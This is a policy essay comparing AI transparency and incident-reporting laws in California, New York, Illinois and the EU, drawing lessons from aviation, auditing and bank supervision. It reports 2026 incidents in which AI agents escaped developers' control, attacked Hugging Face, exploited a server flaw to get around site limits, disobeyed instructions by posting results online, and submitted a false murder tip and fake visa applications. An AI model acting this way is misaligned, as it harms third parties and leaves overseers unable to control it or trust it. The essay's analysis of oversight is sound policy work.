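The European Union asks developers to disclose more to its regulator than to the public. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* is a voluntary code they can sign to show that they comply. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories send their full safety framework, and a full report on each model, to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary"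 to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | Summary, where necessary |
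| Public report on a new model | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Summary, where necessary |
| Full documents to the regulator | Not routinely | Not routinely, but the office may consider requiring frameworks | Not routinely | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breach of the AI Act |

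The AI Office should therefore learn more than any American state, though the European public may be entitled to less information than the Californian public. In practice, the gap between the two publics is smaller, because California requires a developer that sells in both places to publish its framework online, where Europeans can read it too.

### What investors get to read

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which makes it subject to securities law, a much older body of disclosure rules. Before a company lists its shares in the United States, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, its finances, who controls it, and the material risks of investing in it. After listing, the company must report quarterly and annually, and must announce some events within four business days, including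 any cybersecurity incident it judges material.

The penalties for errors in a registration statement can be far larger than those under SB 53. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omits something necessary, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can reach the full price that investors paid.

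The filing also includes information that the AI laws do not require companies to publish. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reported that a trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and that a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance practices, but a company could comply without explaining who can overrule whom.

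But securities law is of limited use here because it protects investors. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. A flaw that put the public in great danger but was unlikely to cost the company money might not qualify. Companies also tend to list every conceivable risk in general terms, since a warning protects them from lawsuits whether or not it helps the reader. For example, Anthropic could have truthfully written "our models may behave in unexpected ways" both before and after its models broke into three organisations, so readers could not have learned of the break-ins from it.

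In the United States, a company can generally stay private and avoid public reporting, however large it grows, if it doesn't list its shares or sell them to the public and has fewer than about 2,000 registered shareholders. Lipton (2020), in *Not Everything Is About Investors*, argues that this is the wrong test. Workers, customers and communities also use what companies disclose to investors, and they don't get that information when a large company raises its money privately. She proposes requiring disclosure for their benefit, based on a company's size rather than how it raises money.

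Britain already requires some disclosure from large private companies. Since 2019, those with more than 2,000 employees, or with turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion, have had to publish a statement about how they are governed. The American AI laws are narrower, but they also impose the same duties on private and listed developers, because those duties depend on computing power and revenue. Private developers still don't have to publish a general account of their finances and who controls them, of the kind that investors can enforce by suing.

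### How well developers have complied

There is no good public measure yet of compliance with SB 53. The nearest is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

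The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large frontier developers do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score, but have little incentive to lead.

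The average score fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that disclose very little. A low score is also not evidence that a company broke the law, because many of the indicators cover matters that SB 53 does not, such as energy use, and the index came out just before the law took effect. The index is more useful as a baseline, showing that even companies with published safety frameworks withheld more than half of the listed items.

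California's biggest action against a frontier developer in 2026 relied on laws older than SB 53. On November 16, the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though the allegations resemble matters that SB 53 covers. The state claims that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

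OpenAI says it has been transparent. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

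One plausible reason for using the older laws is that they let a court order more than the fines SB 53 provides for. In this case the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less per violation than under SB 53, but it also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct. The case shows that a developer's public assurances, including voluntary ones, can have legal consequences outside SB 53, so some companies may make fewer voluntary statements.

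### Whether publication changes conduct

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but other industries have had similar duties for decades. Drinking water is an encouraging case. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of safety rules. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every customer, while smaller ones can often use cheaper methods such as printing it in a newspaper.

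In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared violations before and after the reports began. Only some suppliers had to mail their reports, and the researchers used this difference to separate the effect of the reports from other changes over the same years. Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

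Most households can't change their water supplier, so the improvement must have come from something other than lost sales, perhaps complaints, local politics or managers' dislike of admitting failure in writing. People who never use AI also can't take their business elsewhere, so they would have to rely on the same kinds of pressure.

The water figures have a weakness, however, because suppliers collect the samples themselves. Under one of the main rules, a large system was in violation if more than 5% of a month's samples contained certain bacteria. If 3 of 40 samples are positive, the share is 7.5% and the system is in violation. If the supplier then takes another 20 samples and they are all clean, the share drops to 5% and the violation disappears, though the water is no better. *Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found that some Massachusetts systems did take extra samples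 to avoid violations. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from extra sampling rather than cleaner water. An AI developer could lower its published failure rate in the same way by adding easy test runs.

The evidence from heart surgery is more worrying. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out.

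If a surgeon has 96 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and four who each have a 25% risk, about 2.9 of the 100 will die on average. If the surgeon turns away the four, the expected death rate falls to 2% with no improvement in skill. Adjusting for risk removes some of this advantage but not necessarily all of it.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons behaved this way. They used the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They looked separately at patients who had bypass surgery and at everybody admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so data on the wider group show what happened to the patients they turned away.

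After publication began, bypass operations in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier people. Patients were roughly 4% to 5% healthier than before, relative to those in other states, as measured by their hospital spending in the previous year. One benefit was that very sick patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them. But costs rose, and sicker heart attack patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the reports did more harm than good.

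A developer could avoid hard cases by choosing tests it expects its model to pass or setting thresholds the model is unlikely to reach. It could also keep a troubling model for internal use, since a transparency report is due only on release. That might protect the public if the model were well contained, but internal models were behind the incidents of 2026. A study of published reports alone would miss these models, just as a study of bypass patients alone would have missed the people whom surgeons refused to operate on.

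*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared transparency policies across many fields to explain why some worked and others failed. It found that a policy works only if people receive usable information when they are making a decision and then act differently because of it, and if the company notices the change and finds it worthwhile to improve. Los Angeles restaurants met these conditions when they had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where people choosing a place to eat could see it. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did not, because most people didn't know what to do differently when the level was orange.

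A system card of a hundred pages or more is much harder for an ordinary user to act on than a restaurant grade. Journalists, researchers, business customers and rival companies are more likely to find it useful, and they can turn it into something simpler. Whether developers then respond depends on whether these readers can hurt their interests. Machine-readable summaries in Illinois should make comparison easier, but there is still no agreed equivalent of the restaurant grade.

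### Whether publication is enough

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) argues that lawmakers require disclosure so often because it looks like action and costs the state little, even though people seldom read what they receive. Its main examples are consumer documents, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. Frontier AI documents have expert readers, so the objection that disclosures go unread has less force here.

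Even an expert who reads everything a developer publishes can't stop a release. A developer could report under SB 53 that its new model poses a serious risk, explain that its framework permits release anyway, and go ahead without breaking any duty to publish. The law gives no one the power to block a model, or to demand a better framework just because the current one is weak. A duty to publish that leaves the release decision entirely to the company may also give the public a false sense that somebody is in charge.

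Defenders of the law can reply that publication adds little burden. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so for them much of the work is in keeping their promises. Publication is also easier to adapt than a statute prescribing particular tests, which would have needed rewriting as models improved after 2025. Companies can update their own frameworks in weeks, although they can also use that flexibility to lower their standards. The definition of a frontier model may also become outdated, so SB 53 requires a state department to recommend any necessary changes every year from 2027.

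I think the better defence of requiring publication is that other duties rely on the published standards. An auditor in Illinois will compare what a company did with what it promised, and an employee who wants to report a breach can point to a written rule. Neither would have much to work with if the company's standards were unwritten. But flaws in the published text also weaken these other duties. An auditor who finds that a company did "appropriate testing", as promised, will have learned very little about whether the model is safe.

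## What developers must tell regulators in confidence

Developers must give a government office some of the information they leave out of their public documents. The US state laws require reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risk from models that developers use internally. The EU expects a full report on each new model as well. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force, and New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

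### Which incidents count

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The text from the Illinois General Assembly, which follows California's, covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authority, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
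- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to any of the three states, but it would have to report it to the EU within five days.

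Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 probably fall outside the state definition too. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so only the clause on deception could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another case that OpenAI disclosed that month. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model disobeyed OpenAI, but it's less clear that it deceived the company.

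### Deadlines and offices

METR has compared the rules in all four places. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces California's reporting section. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York office that will receive reports.

| | Who receives reports | Deadline for an incident | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
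| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months (to the agency) |
| EU | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Full report on each model before it goes on the market |

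All three states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, and this may not be the office listed in the table.

Suppose a developer establishes on Monday, June 7, 2027, that it lost control of a model, that the model shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon, and that a patient died. The developer should tell the AI Office by Wednesday, because the model disrupted critical infrastructure. It should tell New York and Illinois by Thursday, and California by June 22. If the model can still reach other hospitals, the developer has until Tuesday to warn an authority that can act.

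The reporting periods also start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on June 7 but need two weeks to confirm it, the Illinois deadline may pass on June 10, while the company could argue it has until July 6 in California.

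Short deadlines produce reports with little detail. In California and Illinois, a developer must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The EU's code of practice requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution that covers the root cause, the chain of events and the repairs. The AI Office could therefore receive the findings of a full investigation, while California has only a brief account written in the first two weeks.

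Members of the public can also file reports with the states, so a company attacked by an AI agent doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. The agencies must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Reports on models used inside the company

Unlike incident reports, the summaries of internal-use risk are supposed to give officials some warning before something goes wrong. They cover models that few outsiders can test and that now do much of the developers' own work. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code as of June 2026. A model doing this work could hide an inconvenient experimental result or sabotage the code that researchers rely on.

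The state laws require little detail about any of this. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework must describe how it assesses that risk, but the law doesn't prescribe what an assessment must cover. A developer that looked briefly at one model might comply by sending a very short summary.

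The EU's model report is much fuller. It describes the model's design and abilities, the safeguards, the role of outside evaluators, and why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It also covers how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or test other models. But the report is due when the developer puts a model on the European market, so a model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic planned for its Model 2, may never have one. For such a model, California's brief summary could be the only regular report any regulator gets.

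Charnock and colleagues have proposed what a useful report on internal deployment would contain. Their questions cover what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Some are quite pointed. They ask whether models typically run without human direction for minutes or for days, which uses the company forbids, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They suggest starting with four questions that would cost companies little to answer:

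1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the systems that train new frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

A vague summary can hide the answer to the last question. A company whose experts check 90% of the changes and one whose experts check 5% could both truthfully tell California that humans oversee the process.

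Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that detect misbehaviour. Developers can usually describe the training publicly, but details of the safeguards are better shared through a secure channel.

They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney had already called for regular reporting in a 2025 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In 2026 Delaney and other colleagues suggested a more exact trigger: a developer would report whenever something undermined its last published "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown. If nothing important had changed, a quarterly report could mostly confirm the previous one.

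This would reduce paperwork, but the developer would be judging whether its own argument still held. With a fixed date, an official can notice when a report is missing. Charnock and colleagues combine the two, which seems sensible. They would also require a report on any new sensitive use, even if the developer thought its old safety case covered it.

They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they expect little deliberate deception because a written record could embarrass a company later. That seems optimistic for internal models, since the record would embarrass the company only if contrary evidence got out.

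### What public-records law protects

Anyone, including journalists and a developer's rivals, can normally request a government agency's documents. But California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, and Illinois exempts both from its Freedom of Information Act. Both states also restrict internal-use reports to officials who specifically need them.

The exemptions stop outsiders from demanding the reports, but officials can still share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing one, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. Each state will eventually publish information about the incidents it has reviewed, but California and Illinois will anonymize and aggregate theirs.

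New York's law makes the internal-use summaries confidential. For other records, the state's general freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger people or computer systems. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act gives wider access to incident reports than California's law does, so a developer may have less control in New York over who reads its reports.

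The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep what developers give it confidential. The EU's general rules on access to documents also let the Commission refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. A European journalist could therefore argue that the public interest in a particular safety report outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. California's exemption for incident reports includes no public interest test.

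### When a company would rather report

A legal duty doesn't guarantee a report, because the developer may be the only party that knows about the incident. A calculation with invented numbers shows how confidentiality could change the developer's decision whether to report.

Suppose a developer finds a fault that nobody outside has noticed. Let C be the cost of reporting it, including lawyers, awkward questions and lost business. If the developer stays silent, there is a probability p that the fault comes out anyway, in which case it pays a fine F and suffers a reputational loss R. A developer that cares only about money will report if

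C < p(F + R).

With p = 0.2, F = $1 million and R = $20 million, staying silent costs the developer an average of 0.2 × $21 million = $4.2 million. If a confidential report costs $1 million, it files the report. If the only option is a public announcement that costs $10 million, it stays silent. At p = 0.5, silence costs an average of $10.5 million, so the developer would report in either case.

The fine hardly matters in this example. It accounts for $200,000 of the $4.2 million, and raising it to the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations would only bring the total to $4.6 million. At p = 0.2, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make public reporting worthwhile. Better detection has a larger effect, since the developer would report in confidence once p passed about 5% and in public once it passed about 48%.

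If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its confidential report will become public, the expected cost of filing rises from $1 million to $4.6 million (0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $10 million), and silence is again cheaper than filing. The practical argument for the public-records exemptions is that they reduce this risk.

The real value of p is unknown, but for a single incident it could be low. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported that two of the three companies Claude broke into earlier in 2026 had not noticed. Many incidents are harder to hide than one. If a developer conceals 20 of them, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, there is a 64% chance that at least one comes out. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers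 were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, and many were not yet public. With so many cases and so many people reviewing them, a policy of silence would probably fail.

The formula leaves out the harm to others that an early warning could prevent. A company has no financial reason to count that harm, which is why the law requires reporting. The formula also assumes that the developer knows about the fault.

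### How aviation got pilots to report

US aviation made reporting easier for the people who had to do it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

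The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots distrusted it because the agency asking them to admit mistakes could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account with their name and phone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and send it back, keeping no copy. They also remove identifying details before the account goes into a public database, so neither the FAA nor readers learn who sent it.

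Separate FAA regulations on immunity bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. In the formula, filing a report removes most of F even if the mistake comes out later.

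NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and has received about 100,000 a year in recent years. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

The system's main weakness is that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file and NASA doesn't verify most of what they write. A rise in reports about one runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous, or that pilots there have started to worry about their licences. NASA also can't order a repair. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between planes and helicopters there over about three years. The aviation authorities had warnings in voluntary reports and the FAA's own data but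 did not act on them in time.

An AI version would have more trouble keeping reports anonymous, because there are few frontier developers. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but an account of an unreleased model breaking out of a test could come from only a handful of companies, and insiders would quickly guess which. Immunity is also easier to justify for a tired pilot than for a company that saved money on security.

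Still, aviation uses protected reports alongside compulsory ones. Airlines must notify investigators immediately of an accident, and the NASA system collects reports of lesser events. The state AI laws cover roughly the equivalent of accidents, but they have no similar system for a break-in or an escape in which nobody gets hurt. Other developers could learn from those events with the least harm. A protected reporting system for AI might work best if it took reports from individual engineers, because they are more like pilots than their employers are.

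### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives a detailed account. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task.

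For example, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file requested, read the script's code, and used a flaw in it to run commands and complete its calculation. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted several by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. A local government's property map sends access tokens to every visitor's browser, and Mythos 5 used them to get public data that the government normally charges for.

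In the case that drew most attention, which began on July 18, Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

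The State Department learned of a separate set of false submissions. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. The department processed none of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A test model submits one visa application |
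| July 18 | Haiku 4.5 submits the false murder tip |
| August | A test model submits 19 more visa applications |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the false tip |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| October 8 | Anthropic meets the police, and tells the State Department about the visa applications |
| October 9 | Anthropic briefs the White House's AI task force; the police and Anthropic publish their accounts |

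The police found the tip in their records, but it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. They saw no sign that anyone had got into their systems. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and that Claude seemed to be generating example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

The department objected anyway. It said that unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators who need answers, and that the model had presented an invented tip as coming from someone who knew about a killing. It also called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The complaint is reasonable. The tip did no damage because the spam filter kept it from investigators, but Anthropic had no way of knowing that until it asked. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent much of the summer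 looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut six days from the 81-day delay. To cut the rest, the company would have had to search its records sooner. Its July review had covered cybersecurity tests, and this was a different kind of exercise.

The incident-reporting laws would probably not have applied, because a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident. Even if they had applied, Anthropic would have reported to a state office, which could have kept the report confidential, and the laws don't require anyone to tell the victim. Data breach laws in every US state do require companies to notify people whose personal information they have exposed. A similar duty to warn people affected by an AI agent would have addressed the police's complaint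 more directly than a faster report to that office.

### The White House and the European Commission respond

The White House tried to create such a duty the same day. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. But the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, as Curi and colleagues point out. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

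A federal system could eventually replace the state ones. California and Illinois can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that complies with it need not report to the state, so the state office might receive nothing. Illinois can do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits. The October statement seems much too vague to qualify in either state.

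By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and fine a company that gives misleading answers.

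An inquiry lets the regulator ask about events that the company didn't think it had to report, but the regulator has to hear about them first. In this case the regulator could start from what the companies had already said in public. A developer might conclude that speaking openly invites investigation, which would raise C in the formula. The Commission could limit this effect by being more lenient with companies that came forward than with those it caught.

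The inquiries may also fail on a point of law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the companies' tests. The attack on Hugging Face involved both a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and a more capable model that the company had not released. The exemption fits the unreleased model better, so the Commission could be entitled to answers only about GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model.

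## What regulators keep secret and what they must release

When a developer reports a danger in confidence, outsiders have to trust the regulator as well as the developer, because they can't see what officials do with the warning.

Suppose that one new model in five has a serious fault and developers report every fault to the regulator. A diligent regulator gets 90% of the faults fixed before release, so 2% of the models on sale have a fault that officials knew about. A lax regulator gets only 20% fixed, so 16% of the models on sale have one. If neither regulator publishes anything, customers can't tell which kind they have.

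US regulators of auditors and banks have kept secrets like these for decades. Some later became public, so there is evidence of what the regulators did with them.

### How the audit regulator splits its reports

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It divides each report into the parts that PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* sets out:

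| Part | Contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Possible breaches of the rules on auditors' independence | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality controls | Only if the firm doesn't fix them in time |

Take a firm whose staff accepted clients' estimates in five audits without testing them. Part I describes the five audits. Part II might explain that the firm rewards partners for keeping clients happy and that nobody reviews their work. According to PCAOB's *Remediation*, the process then runs as follows:

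1. The board issues the report. The firm gets all of it, and the public gets Part I.
2. The firm has 12 months to address the criticisms in Part II, and sends the board an account of its repairs.
3. The board's staff evaluate the repairs, and the board decides whether it is satisfied.
4. If it is satisfied, the criticisms stay secret. If not, it publishes them.

The law requires this secrecy, but the board decides much else about the reports. According to *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, the board chose in its early days not to name the companies whose audits had gone wrong.

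A firm has a reason to fix its controls as long as fixing them is less of a burden than the embarrassment of having the defects published. The drawback is that investors may rely for at least a year on an auditor whose controls the regulator considers defective.

The wait is often much longer. In October 2011 the board published its criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that the board saw "cause for concern" in the firm's quality controls and its systems for staying independent. According to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*, the firm too often relied only on what a client's managers had said as evidence for an important part of an audit. Deloitte said the board had mischaracterised its practices.

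*No news is bad news*, a study covering 2007 to 2015, notes that the board released its criticisms of the largest firms one to four years later than expected. One cause is negotiation over the repairs, according to Ho in *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems*. The board didn't release its criticisms from its 2020 inspection of Deloitte until July 2024. If the board has released nothing once the 12 months have passed, the firm may have fixed its faults or may still be arguing about them. Outsiders can't tell which, because the board doesn't comment on individual cases.

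Publication seems to hurt firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports and found that the number of faults in them affected whether smaller firms gave up their registration, which they need to audit listed companies. Audit fees also tended to fall after publication, while audit quality rose as firms worked on the faults.

The clearest evidence on Deloitte itself comes from a different public rebuke, in December 2007, when the board censured the firm and fined it $1 million over a flawed audit. Over the next three years Deloitte had more trouble keeping and winning clients, and its fees grew more slowly. Yet there is little or no evidence that its audits differed in quality from those of its three big rivals, either before or after, so it isn't clear that clients got better audits as a result. Public criticism also doesn't always lead firms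 to fix their problems. The board went on to criticise Deloitte and Grant Thornton for quality control problems four years in a row, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*.

By 2026 the four largest audit firms' results in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) considers whether the firms became much better or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, pushed it to go easier on them. Because the board's internal work is secret, any answer is partly speculation.

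An AI regulator could copy the conditional secrecy, but it would need a shorter deadline. A developer may release several models in 12 months, so requiring the repair before the next release would make more sense. The regulator should also have to announce on the deadline whether it is satisfied, dissatisfied or undecided.

### Why bank supervisors keep secrets

Bank examiners keep more from the public, and usually set no date for releasing it. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as management and liquidity, and send it a list of faults to correct. The bank is not allowed to show either to its investors. The main reason is the risk of a run. If depositors learn that a bank is weak and all withdraw at once, it can fail over a fault it could have fixed in a few months.

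The Federal Reserve has made an exception for stress tests, which estimate how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. It first published each bank's results in May 2009, during the financial crisis. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The results helped calm investors, partly because the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

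In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) worked out when a regulator should publish the results of bank stress tests. In their model, a bank has an asset to sell and needs a minimum amount of cash to continue a profitable business. The regulator knows what the asset is worth, but buyers don't.

Suppose each of ten banks needs 100 to survive. Six have assets worth 110 and four have assets worth 90. If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers pay every bank the average, 102, and all ten survive. If it publishes everything, the four weak banks get only 90 and fail. Secrecy works as a kind of insurance among the banks, which full disclosure removes.

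In a worse year, three banks have assets worth 110 and seven have assets worth 90. The average is 96, so all ten fail if the regulator stays silent. Full disclosure saves the three strong banks. But the regulator can save six if it passes three weak banks along with the three strong ones and announces only which banks passed, because the average value in that group is exactly 100.

The example assumes that the banks don't know the value of their own assets either. A strong bank that did know might refuse to sell for 100, and the regulator might then need a more complicated set of grades.

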